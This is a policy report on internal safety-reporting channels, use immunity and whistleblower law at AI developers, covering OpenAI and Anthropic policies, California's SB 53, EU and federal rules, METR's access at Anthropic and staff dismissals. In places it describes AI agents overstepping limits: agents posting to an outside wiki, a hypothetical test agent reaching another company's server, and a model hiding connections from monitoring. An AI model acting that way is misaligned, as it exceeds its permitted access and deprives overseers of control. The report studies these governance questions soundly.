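# Protected internal review channels and use immunity for AI developers' staff

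## What a protected review channel is and what use immunity promises

A protected internal review channel is a route inside a company for reporting safety concerns, with a reviewer who must examine each report and some stated protection for the person who makes it. Some AI developers already let staff take concerns to an internal channel. The usual protection is a ban on retaliation, which means the company promises not to punish anyone for reporting. This is of limited help to a person whose report reveals her own mistake, because the company can still punish her for the mistake.

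Use immunity is a promise that the company will not use a person's own statements to punish her, although it may still punish her on other evidence. The term comes from US criminal procedure, where the government can compel testimony in exchange for such a promise. For any developer considering use immunity, the main questions are whether it makes staff more candid and whether it lets people escape consequences they ought to face. No AI developer appears to have tested the arrangement, so most of the evidence comes from other industries, experiments and the courts.

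### Why staff see problems first, and why reporting can expose them

Developers do much of their work with models before releasing them publicly, or without ever releasing them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently determine which systems a company runs internally, what those systems can do or how staff use them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes internal models as more capable than public ones, and notes that insiders may work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's safety filters.

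Outsiders sometimes discover incidents that a developer has not disclosed. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software) wrote to outside websites. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German developer wiki, and they rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. They were lucky that the agents used a wiki, because posts on a private server would have left the public nothing to rebuild. Fortune (2026) reported that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents.

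Early warning therefore depends heavily on employees. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* explains that for a warning to reach a regulator, an insider has to recognise the problem, understand its regulatory significance and accept a career risk that remains despite legal protection. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) adds divided loyalty as an obstacle, and describes a hypothetical engineer who finds a severe safety flaw and whose research lead threatens to fire them for speaking up. That engineer has done nothing wrong, but in practice the person who knows most about a run that went badly is often the person who started it.

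Procedure requires another hypothetical engineer to switch off internet access before she tests an agent. She knows the rule, but she is in a hurry and the agent needs to download a software package, so she leaves the access on. Overnight the agent connects to another company's server. She notices the next morning, but nobody else does. If she reports it, her colleagues can close the route, warn the server's owner and find out whether other teams skip the same step, but she will also have admitted to her employer that she broke the rule.

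Her report is self-implicating, meaning that it reveals a mistake or rule violation by its author. The most damaging line is "I knew the rule", since a company may well treat a deliberate breach more harshly than a slip. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), for example, classes intentional violations of its AI policies as misconduct. Her admission that she knew the rule is also the most useful part of the report, because a rule that busy people knowingly skip needs a different fix from one that nobody has heard of.

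### From intake to escalation

At intake, someone records the report, when it arrived and the terms on which the engineer makes it. She needs to know those terms before she speaks. If she has already described the run to her manager over chat, the immunity may not cover those messages. Companies tend to offer several reporting channels, from a line manager to an anonymous hotline, and a company that adds immunity has to decide which of them it applies to.

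The report then goes to an independent reviewer, a person or body that does not answer to the managers whose decisions are in question. The reviewer's first job here is to make sure someone stops the agent, cancels any credentials it holds and tells the owner of the server. None of these steps depends on deciding who is to blame.

Investigation is harder because it can aim both to learn how the agent got out and to decide whether anyone deserves punishment. Use immunity more or less forces the company to give these jobs to different people, with the engineer's statement going only to those who work on the safety problem. Existing policies may not sort her report neatly. OpenAI has separate tracks for misconduct and AI safety concerns, and her report would fit both.

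Next, somebody with authority has to change something or give a reason for leaving it alone. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a hypothetical government-led effort to build artificial general intelligence, calls for a dissent channel that resolves concerns rather than just logging them. The reporter should then hear what the reviewer found, what the company will do and by when. Without an answer, the engineer cannot tell whether the company considered and rejected her concern or lost her email, and she has no sound basis for deciding whether to take the matter further.

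Escalating a case usually means taking it to the board. In the design that *How to design an AI ethics board* describes, the ethics board can bring a case to the directors, especially their risk committee, who can then press management. A case can also go to a regulator, and sometimes the law requires the company to report it. California requires developers to report certain incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. According to a summary by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, the deadline is 15 days for cases such as a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls, and 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The engineer's run probably falls outside both categories, since she left the access open herself and the agent didn't need to deceive anyone. If the agent had also hidden the connection from monitoring software, the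 company might have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, and that period might start with her report.

### Six protections that people confuse

**Anonymity** means that the company does not learn who made the report. It does not restrict what the company can do if it works out the name. An anonymous line with two-way messaging lets the reviewer ask follow-up questions, but each detailed answer narrows down who the reporter could be, and a detailed account of the reporter's own test run is almost enough to identify them.

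**Confidentiality** means that the recipient knows the engineer's name and shares it only within a limited circle. It does not limit what the people in that circle may do with the name. If they include the people who handle discipline, confidentiality alone does not stop them from opening a case against the engineer.

**Anti-retaliation protection** bars employers from punishing employees for reporting concerns. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that where a statute provides this protection, an employee who suffers retaliation can typically sue or file a complaint with an agency, and may win money or get her old job back. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, recommends in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) that the law protect any disclosure based on a reasonable belief, so that an employee who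 is honestly mistaken about the danger would still be protected.

But statutory protection often depends on the subject of the report, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that conduct can plainly violate a company's safety policy without breaking any law. The engineer's larger problem is proving motive. Her employer may dismiss her for leaving the internet access on, as long as it does not do so because of her report, and its reasons are hard to prove. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch make this complaint about a dismissal at OpenAI in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). In another dispute, in October 2026, OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, while one of them said that they were fired for putting safety first (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute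 over AI risks*, 2026). Under a retaliation ban, a judge must decide which account of the managers' motives to believe.

With **use immunity**, a dispute is about what evidence the company used rather than its motives. The company may not put the engineer's statement in a disciplinary file, quote it in a dismissal letter or confront her with it at a hearing, but it may use the statement to repair the test environment. It is unclear whether it may also use the statement to take her off agent work, which is a precaution but feels like a penalty. A careful promise would settle this. In its basic form, the immunity also lets the company follow up what she wrote. If she mentions that a colleague was online that night, investigators can interview him and rely on his account.

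**Derivative-use immunity** closes that route by extending the promise to evidence found by following up her statement. To punish her, the company needs an independent source, meaning evidence it obtained without any help from the protected statement. The drawback, called taint, is that the company may lose otherwise usable evidence because nobody can show that it came from an independent source.

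**Transactional immunity** is a promise not to punish the reported conduct, whatever other evidence exists. It is the easiest of these promises for a frightened employee to understand, but also the easiest to abuse, because someone who hears that investigators are about to catch them can report first and avoid punishment. Use immunity protects that person much less, since investigators can still use the evidence they already have.

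Any of these immunities can carry exclusions, which are categories of conduct the promise does not cover, such as deliberate harm or crime. Their wording matters because an exclusion for "unauthorised access to computers" might cover the engineer whose agent reached a stranger's server, and she would have to guess whether it did before saying anything. A company's promise also does not bind a prosecutor or the server's owner.

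Two other things resemble use immunity but would not help the engineer. The first is the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, which gives immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. According to LawAI, this covers the act of disclosure, not what the discloser did beforehand. The second is leniency. In its statement on the three dismissals, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI promised to remain "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes". This describes how the company intends to use its discretion, so the engineer would learn whether it applied to her only after she had confessed.

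### When server logs already recorded the run

Suppose a server log shows the engineer's account, the network setting and the outside connection. How well she is protected depends on whether anyone had looked at the log before she came forward. The table shows whether the company could punish her for the run under each protection alone.

| Protection | No log exists | Staff open the log because of her report | Security staff had already found the log |
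|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Only if it works out who she is | Yes, the log names her account | Yes |
| Confidentiality | Yes, if those who know her name may discipline her | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-retaliation protection | Yes, on her own admission | Yes | Yes |
| Use immunity | Only on other evidence, such as a colleague's account | Yes, on the log | Yes, on the log |
| Derivative-use immunity | Only on evidence from an independent source | No | Yes, on the log |
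| Transactional immunity | No | No | No |

At a company that logs everything, plain use immunity can give an employee little protection, because her report leads staff to a log that is enough to discipline her. Derivative-use immunity bars the company from using that log against her, even though it was already on the company's own machines. The company might object that a routine audit would have found the log a week later. On a strict reading, that does not make the log an independent source, because nobody actually obtained it that way. A sensible company would settle this point beforehand in the wording of its immunity promise. It would also keep a dated record of what its security staff already held when each report came in, which is the easiest way to defend against a claim that its evidence came from the report.

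A log can show that the internet access was on, but not that the engineer knew the rule and chose to ignore it. So even if security staff found the log first, use immunity keeps her admission "I knew the rule" out of the disciplinary case. If the company dismisses people for deliberate breaches and retrains them for slips, that admission may determine whether she keeps her job. Use immunity therefore gives her a reason to be frank with the reviewer even in a heavily monitored workplace. It would also protect a reckless colleague if nobody could prove his recklessness without his own words.

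### What makes a reviewer independent

Whoever appoints, pays and can remove the reviewer can influence the reviewer's findings. If the head of research can do all three, the engineer is in effect reporting to the head of research. A company can reduce this influence by having a board committee appoint the reviewer for a fixed term, allowing removal only for causes set in advance, and preventing the managers under review from cutting the reviewer's budget.

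Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) holds that outside evaluators of models and safety practices should own no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This is a useful benchmark for the financial independence of internal reviewers, and an in-house compliance officer paid partly in shares would not meet it. In-house lawyers have a further conflict. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites a warning from the National Whistleblower Center that these lawyers owe their duty to the company, not to the person reporting.

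A reviewer also needs access and some freedom to speak. Anthropic lets METR publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. But Anthropic has also told its staff to withhold some categories of information from METR, including model architectures, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. A reviewer of staff reports working under the same terms could not properly examine a warning about a new architecture, which is the kind of concern that the three researchers dismissed by OpenAI say they had raised. A reviewer from outside the company may also need a lot of help to follow a technical report, and *How to design an AI ethics board* requires at least one member with relevant expertise.

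If the engineer's manager or the disciplinary team reads her original report, which is in her own words and carries her name, the company will struggle to show later that any evidence against her came from an independent source. It is safer for the reviewer to keep the original and pass on a summary of what the agent did and what needs fixing. If only four people run that agent, the summary may still identify her.

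## What AI developers' policies and AI laws now provide

AIWI rates OpenAI's reporting policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's, but the policy provides neither use immunity nor leniency for staff who report their own violations. The main AI laws provide neither. An employee who reports a safety problem can usually rely on a ban on retaliation and an anonymous reporting line. Whether she has a right to an answer depends on her employer, where she works and how her report is classified.

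### OpenAI's two tracks

The January 2026 version of OpenAI's policy is open to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company (OpenAI, 2026). Contractors should go to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The policy defines a safety concern as any good-faith concern that a product, model or service could harm customers, third parties or society. Someone who believes that a launch process has a gap, or that a known risk has too few safeguards, can report it without alleging that anyone broke a rule. This definition covers more than most whistleblower laws do, which suits a field where many worrying things are legal.

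OpenAI staff can report suspected misconduct to a manager, HR, the legal team, the compliance team, security investigators or the Integrity Line, an anonymous service that the company introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI prefers that staff raise safety concerns in ordinary working discussions because, it says, evaluating them takes a lot of context. Anyone who finds that uncomfortable or ineffective can go to the compliance team, which also manages the Integrity Line.

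OpenAI handles misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assigns an investigator and, barring extenuating circumstances, updates the reporter within 30 days. In some cases, including those about retaliation, staff may check on the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. For a safety concern, Compliance and subject-matter experts review whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If the reviewers aren't satisfied, they can escalate the matter to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI specifies that this review is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it, but tells the reporter when it ends.

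OpenAI's policy gives little detail on how the company handles reports about the people who receive them. OpenAI confirms that a team has no conflict of interest before assigning it a misconduct report. The policy states no route for a complaint about the head of Compliance or the chief executive, although staff may always go to an outside authority without telling the company first.

The policy comes closest to limiting the use of a reporter's own words in its promise to share information only "on a strict need-to-know basis". This is a confidentiality rule, and on the misconduct track the people who need to know include those who decide on discipline. The investigator discusses the findings with partners such as HR, then goes to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". Nothing in the policy stops the investigator from sharing the reporter's own account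 along with the findings. OpenAI also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation, so a manager could give a reporter a lower performance rating for the conduct she reported.

Intentional violations count as misconduct, so the engineer who knowingly left internet access on while testing an agent could move her report from the safety track to the disciplinary one by admitting she knew the rule. Leaving out the admission might not protect her, because OpenAI's examples of misconduct also include bypassing access controls, with no mention of intent. Her best use of the Integrity Line is probably to ask about this anonymously before giving details.

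OpenAI's earlier policy (OpenAI, 2024) was worse for safety concerns. If a concern did not allege misconduct, OpenAI referred it to the teams responsible for the subject, which could easily include the team whose decision the reporter disputed. Feedback was at the company's discretion. But the 2024 policy also prohibited staff from trying to identify anonymous reporters, and OpenAI has since dropped that ban. It now says that it has no access to metadata that would reveal the reporter's identity, and promises to respect requests for anonymity. Those assurances are useful, but OpenAI should restore the ban because it also covered managers who try to work out the reporter's name from the details of the report.

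AIWI judged that OpenAI's revised policy fully or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. Counting the new deadlines among those three seems generous, because they are in the misconduct procedure and AIWI is mainly concerned with safety. Its remaining criticisms are more persuasive. The policy gives reporters no way to appeal an outcome and includes no figures on how the system performs. Outside the EU, OpenAI does not promise to ask for consent before sharing information that could identify a reporter. AIWI also doubts that staff could enforce the company's promises in court where they go further than the law, since US technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss employees at will. The same doubt would apply to a promise of use immunity in a staff policy.

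### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's public commitments on testing and safeguarding its models. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), other kinds of misconduct fall under internal policies that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic wrote the whistleblowing policy for employees and board members, though research partners and evaluation organisations seem able to use the reporting channel too.

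Reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan at the time), and people can send them anonymously through NAVEX, an outside firm's software. Reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president instead, which is a clearer rule than anything in OpenAI's policy. This does not make the reviewer independent, because a senior executive receives the report either way, and the officer who receives complaints about the Responsible Scaling Policy also has a large part in running it.

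Anthropic's anonymous channel is specifically for potential breaches of the RSP, so its scope shrinks when the company withdraws a commitment from that policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises Anthropic for retreating, in RSP 3.0 (early 2026), from its commitment to pause development. Failing to honour a withdrawn commitment is no longer noncompliance, so an employee who objects has no ground for using the channel. OpenAI's broader definition of a safety concern does not shrink in this way. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists two other routes, an emergency alert system for incidents of potentially harmful use and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

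On retaliation, Anthropic treats raising an RSP breach internally as legally protected activity, though AIWI could not tell which law the company had in mind. AIWI gave Anthropic credit for promising to monitor compliance with the policy through internal and external reviews, and urged it to publish how many people use the channel and what comes of their reports. AIWI's account of the policy mentions no limit on how Anthropic may use a reporter's own statements, and no leniency for people who report their own breaches. AIWI offered first thoughts rather than a full evaluation, so this omission is weaker evidence than the absence of such a clause from the full text of OpenAI's policy.

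OpenAI's policy may be partly public relations, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, because the company first released it after a damaging row over restrictive non-disclosure agreements. AIWI regards Anthropic as the first company to publish its policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. Whatever the motive, publishing a policy lets staff and outsiders hold the company to its specific wording.

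### What is known of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In January 2026 AIWI reported that none of Google, Meta and xAI had published its whistleblowing policy. Google's code of conduct does describe channels for raising concerns and bans retaliation, for contractors as well as employees. Meta's code refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found no link to that document and no public copy. xAI has said that its employees are protected when they report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.

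Most of what outsiders know about the unpublished policies comes from a questionnaire for the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Four developers answered up to 16 questions about their arrangements. The table gives their answers on four subjects.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns covered | Breaches of law or of the safety framework, other credible safety risks, and pressure to suppress concerns | The same, plus misleading claims about AI to outsiders | Same as Anthropic | Breaches of law only |
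| Anonymous reports | Technical protection, plus confidentiality for named reporters | Same as OpenAI | Technical protection | Allowed, with no technical measures specified |
| Protection for going outside the company | Under every condition listed | Under every condition listed | Under every condition listed | Only for reports to a competent regulator |
| Detail on retaliation | Penalties for people who retaliate | Penalties, and a procedure for investigating claims | Same as Anthropic | Neither |

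These are the companies' own descriptions, though readers can check OpenAI's against its published policy. The question about disclosures outside the company included journalists and civil-society groups as well as regulators. OpenAI chose the answer for the fullest protection, then noted that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. The published policy protects reports to authorities, but it lists media leaks as an example of misconduct and mentions protection for public disclosure only in the EU appendix. OpenAI's answer was generous to itself even though anyone could look up the policy, so the answers about unpublished policies deserve some suspicion.

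Google DeepMind claimed the firmest deadlines. It said it acknowledges a report within 7 days, gives an update within 30 and reaches a final outcome within 90, and that reporters may escalate to leadership or regulators if it misses a deadline. OpenAI and xAI said they had no specific timelines, though OpenAI's came about two months later. If Google's answer is accurate, its staff have a stronger written promise than OpenAI's, but nobody outside the company can read it.

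All four companies also claimed that the staff who handle whistleblowing reports can open investigations without management's permission, including into senior managers, and can hire outside experts. None claimed to specify remedies, such as compensation or reinstatement, for a reporter who suffers retaliation. This matters to employees deciding whether to report, because punishing a manager for retaliation does not restore a lost job.

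### What the gradings measure

The Future of Life Institute grades nine developers on 37 indicators. Three concern whistleblowing: whether the company's policy is public, the policy's quality, and the company's reporting culture and track record. These three and a fourth, on company structure, make up the "governance and accountability" domain. Seven reviewers grade each domain from A to F and choose how to weight its indicators. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic received a B for this domain, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and xAI an F. Readers cannot infer a separate whistleblowing grade from these, because a company's legal structure also affects them.

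Meta's result shows why the grade should include a company's track record, since a good policy does little to reassure staff who can see how the company treats its critics. The Institute considered Meta's policy reasonable in quality but objected that the company was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract that stops someone criticising the company) and suppressing dissent in other ways.

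AIWI measures policies against EU law and the principles of the anti-corruption group Transparency International. It also asks staff to be cautious about internal channels in general, citing figures from securities cases. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US securities regulator involved people who had first reported internally. A high share is to be expected if most whistleblowers start inside the company, and AIWI also reports that 75% of successful whistleblowers at the same agency in 2021 had done so. The 95% figure alone is therefore not a strong argument for going straight to a regulator. The gap between 75% and 95% may still mean something, but the two figures describe different groups of people, so they can't be used to determine how much riskier internal reporting is.

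None of the 16 questions in the Institute's 2025 survey covers limits on the use of a reporter's own statements or more lenient treatment of self-reported violations, and neither does AIWI's list of gaps in OpenAI's policy. A developer that adopted use immunity would therefore earn no direct credit on the survey. The people who assess company policies have not been asking for use immunity, so its absence from those policies does not show that anyone considered and rejected it.

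### California's duty to run a channel

California has the most specific law on internal reporting at AI developers. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its ban on retaliation applies to every developer of a frontier model, which the act defines as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports.

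The act reserves that channel for "covered employees", meaning staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests agents for dangerous behaviour would probably qualify, but a product engineer who happened to find the same behaviour might not. AIWI notes that OpenAI lets all its staff use its anonymous line for these concerns, and recommends that other companies do the same.

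A covered employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The engineer's overnight run falls well short of that. But the act also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so her report might qualify if the rule about internet access is part of the framework, though probably not if the rule appears only in an internal handbook.

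The developer must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. These duties are modest, but they address two common failures, in which the person who reported never hears back or the board never learns of the report. The developer still chooses who investigates, and the directors have no duty to overrule anyone.

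AIWI could not find the monthly updates, the quarterly reports to directors or a separate process for accusations against senior leaders in OpenAI's policy. It also found no commitment to notify staff each year of their rights under SB 53. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do all of this in practice. On monthly updates, the policy falls further short than AIWI suggests. AIWI counts OpenAI's 30-day update as partial compliance, but that update applies to misconduct reports. SB 53 is largely about catastrophic safety risks, and for reports about those OpenAI promises news only at the end of the process.

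SB 53 contains no use immunity, but it has an unusual rule that bears on self-implicating reports. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even if she had not reported. Read literally, this could help the engineer a good deal, because her employer would never have learned about the run, and could not have dismissed her for it, if she had kept quiet. The employer would reply that she should be compared with an employee whose breach came to light in some other way. This second reading is less literal but makes more sense as policy for a statute against retaliation, because the first would turn the statute into something close to immunity without anyone having decided to grant it. Until a court adopts the first reading, an employee would be unwise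 to confess in reliance on it.

### Rules in the EU, New York and Illinois

EU law covers more employers. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires companies with at least 50 workers to operate an internal channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. An impartial person or department must follow up on reports. Since August 2026 the directive has also applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. OpenAI adds the necessary terms in a country appendix to its policy, where it names Compliance as the impartial function. It also promises not to reveal a reporter's identity to anyone beyond authorised staff without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. The appendix extends the policy's protection to job applicants, shareholders, suppliers and people who help a reporter. An OpenAI researcher in Dublin therefore has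 better written protection than one doing the same job in San Francisco.

The directive comes closer to immunity than any of the American AI laws, but it would not help the engineer. It protects a reporter from liability for acquiring the information she reports, unless she committed a separate crime in getting it. She remains liable for any other act that was unrelated to the report or not necessary for revealing the breach. The protection could cover copying an internal document to prove a violation, but not leaving the internet access on, since that act was the problem itself rather than a means of exposing it.

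The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) highlights the code's measure on healthy risk culture, which lists telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and publishing it on the company's website as examples. Because these are only examples, a developer that signs the code can argue that it complies by other means.

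New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulates frontier developers but does not require an internal channel or add whistleblower protections. Staff there must rely on the state's general labour law, which bars retaliation against an employee who tells a supervisor or a public body about something she reasonably believes is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois's Whistleblower Act has offered similar protection for reports to supervisors, officers and board members since January 2025. Both laws cover warnings about activity that is dangerous but legal. They do not guarantee the reporter an answer or prevent her employer from acting on what she admits.

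### The federal bills

The main federal proposal on this subject is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that he tried to pass it quickly in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and that the bill was still pending in early November. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

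The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a lapse that could let others, including foreign entities, steal or hack AI technology. A violation is a breach of federal law in developing or using AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to the public. Including such failures would partly address a 2024 complaint by 13 current and former AI company employees, cited by Sayidali and colleagues, that whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

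The bill would protect internal reports as well as reports to the government, unlike an anti-retaliation provision in federal securities law that leaves out people who report only to their employer. It would ban retaliation and provide a way to enforce the ban, so it could supplement California's rules. But it would not require a company to set up a channel, appoint a reviewer or answer a report within a set time, and it would give the engineer no immunity for what she did.

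Other bills in Congress could displace the state duties. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents. It would also have suspended, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Such a clause would probably cover SB 53's duties on safety frameworks. It is less clear whether it would cover SB 53's channel for employees, because California could argue that this requirement regulates employment, and a developer could answer that the duty exists only because the company trains frontier models.

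In July a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, took over part of that draft. It proposes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Trahan has since been rewriting it. The new version would override only state AI laws less stringent than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him after Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January.

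California's channel requirement would probably survive under a clause of that kind. The reported changes cover incident reports, and disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. If the final bill has nothing on internal channels, SB 53 could hardly be less stringent on that subject. The June draft would have been a much greater threat. Neither version was law as of 1 December 2026, so California's duties remained in force.

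### METR inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators who work inside a company give staff someone to talk to who does not report to their managers. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. METR can publish without permission, and if Anthropic redacts part of an assessment, METR may publicly dispute the redaction without revealing the redacted material.

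This lets METR tell the public that a problem exists, which neither OpenAI's Compliance team nor Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can do. But it provides only part of an independent channel. METR's role is to assess risks, incidents and practices, and the published terms don't require it to examine an individual employee's report or reply to the employee. It also can't make Anthropic fix anything. Anthropic chose METR, and experts cited by Reuters regard companies' control over who reviews them as a threat to independence.

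METR has already interviewed key Anthropic employees for its review of a 2025 pilot risk report, which also drew on internal documents and written answers. METR lists all three as evidence that Anthropic shared. This is a reasonable way to learn how a system works, but it is poorly suited to hearing from frightened junior engineers, who are unlikely to be key employees and may not want anyone to know they have something to report. The day before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

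Privacy would help keep a manager from listening in, but it is less clear what protects the employee afterwards. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, says Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Neither this account nor Reuters' mentions a specific ban on retaliation for those conversations or a limit on using what someone tells METR. The law may not cover the conversations either. SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, to a person with authority over the employee, and to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A METR evaluator with an Anthropic laptop does not clearly fit any of these categories.

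Staff also need to know exactly what the ban on sharing model architecture with METR covers, because a researcher may find it hard to explain a risk without describing the design that causes it. After the three dismissals at OpenAI, people at other companies have good reason to want the ban's limits in writing.

Publication can also expose staff who implicate themselves in a report. If the engineer tells METR about her overnight run and METR includes the incident in a public assessment, Anthropic could read about an agent with internet access that connected to another company's server, check its logs for a matching run and find her user account. This could happen even if METR never named her or repeated anything she said. To protect her, Anthropic would have to promise not to use METR's findings to discipline the people who supplied information for them, which is a form of derivative-use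 immunity. It could add that promise to the arrangement fairly easily, because METR's purpose is to assess the company, not to discipline its staff.

### Channels that must settle a dispute

Most of these arrangements don't specify what happens when a report is clear, the reporter is safe from retaliation, and management disagrees with her. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes a dissent channel that would have to resolve concerns rather than only log them, and no published company policy goes that far.

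When staff raise a concern through OpenAI's safety track, Compliance asks whether the right people considered the question with enough information. Suppose a researcher thinks the monitoring on a new internal model is too weak. If the Safety Advisory Group did so last week and approved the model, Compliance can close the case without anyone deciding whether the researcher was correct. OpenAI warns staff that not every concern will end to their complete satisfaction, which is reasonable, since a company cannot stop work whenever an employee objects. But the researcher was asking for a second look at whether the decision was right, and Compliance reviews only how it was made.

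A channel with a duty to resolve would need somebody who can rule on the substance, a date for the ruling and written reasons. It would also need some power to delay the disputed step, or the ruling could arrive after the model is in use. Developers are weakest on this last requirement. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. An appeal to a group that the chief executive can overrule may alert him to a problem, but it is much less useful if he already knows about the problem and wants to go ahead.

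Written reasons could harm someone in the engineer's position, because a ruling that sets out the facts could reveal her admission to everyone who reads it. But a ruling can be useful without those facts. For example, it could require every team to block internet access automatically before an agent test, and give as the reason that staff under time pressure had been skipping the manual step, without identifying them.

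## AI staff who reported or were dismissed, 2024 to 2026

Most public knowledge of how AI companies treat staff who raise concerns comes from cases that went badly. When a researcher reports a flaw and her company fixes it, outsiders have no reason to hear about it. Transformer's correspondent, who has worked with many whistleblowers, finds that they usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, and then try an official channel before they approach a journalist. The cases that reach the press are therefore mostly ones in which internal reporting failed, so they don't show how often it fails. Most of the best-documented cases also concern OpenAI, which may reflect the attention it attracts as much as its conduct.

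### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, and it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which worked on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Izmailov had also spent time on that team.

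Aschenbrenner later gave his account publicly, and the blogger thezvi summarised it in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about what he saw as terrible cybersecurity at OpenAI, and the company did not respond. After a major security incident, he gave the memo to the board, and OpenAI admonished him for it. He believes the company then looked for a reason to fire him. It accused him of a leak, but he says he only shared a benign brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He maintains that he disclosed nothing confidential. More than a week after Aschenbrenner published his account, thezvi had seen no response from OpenAI.

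Aschenbrenner also points out that he refused to sign a November 2023 staff letter demanding that the board resign after it removed Sam Altman as chief executive. His refusal is weak evidence of a motive for firing him. About 95% of staff signed, but Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* names three other safety-minded employees who appear not to have signed, and it does not suggest that OpenAI fired any of them.

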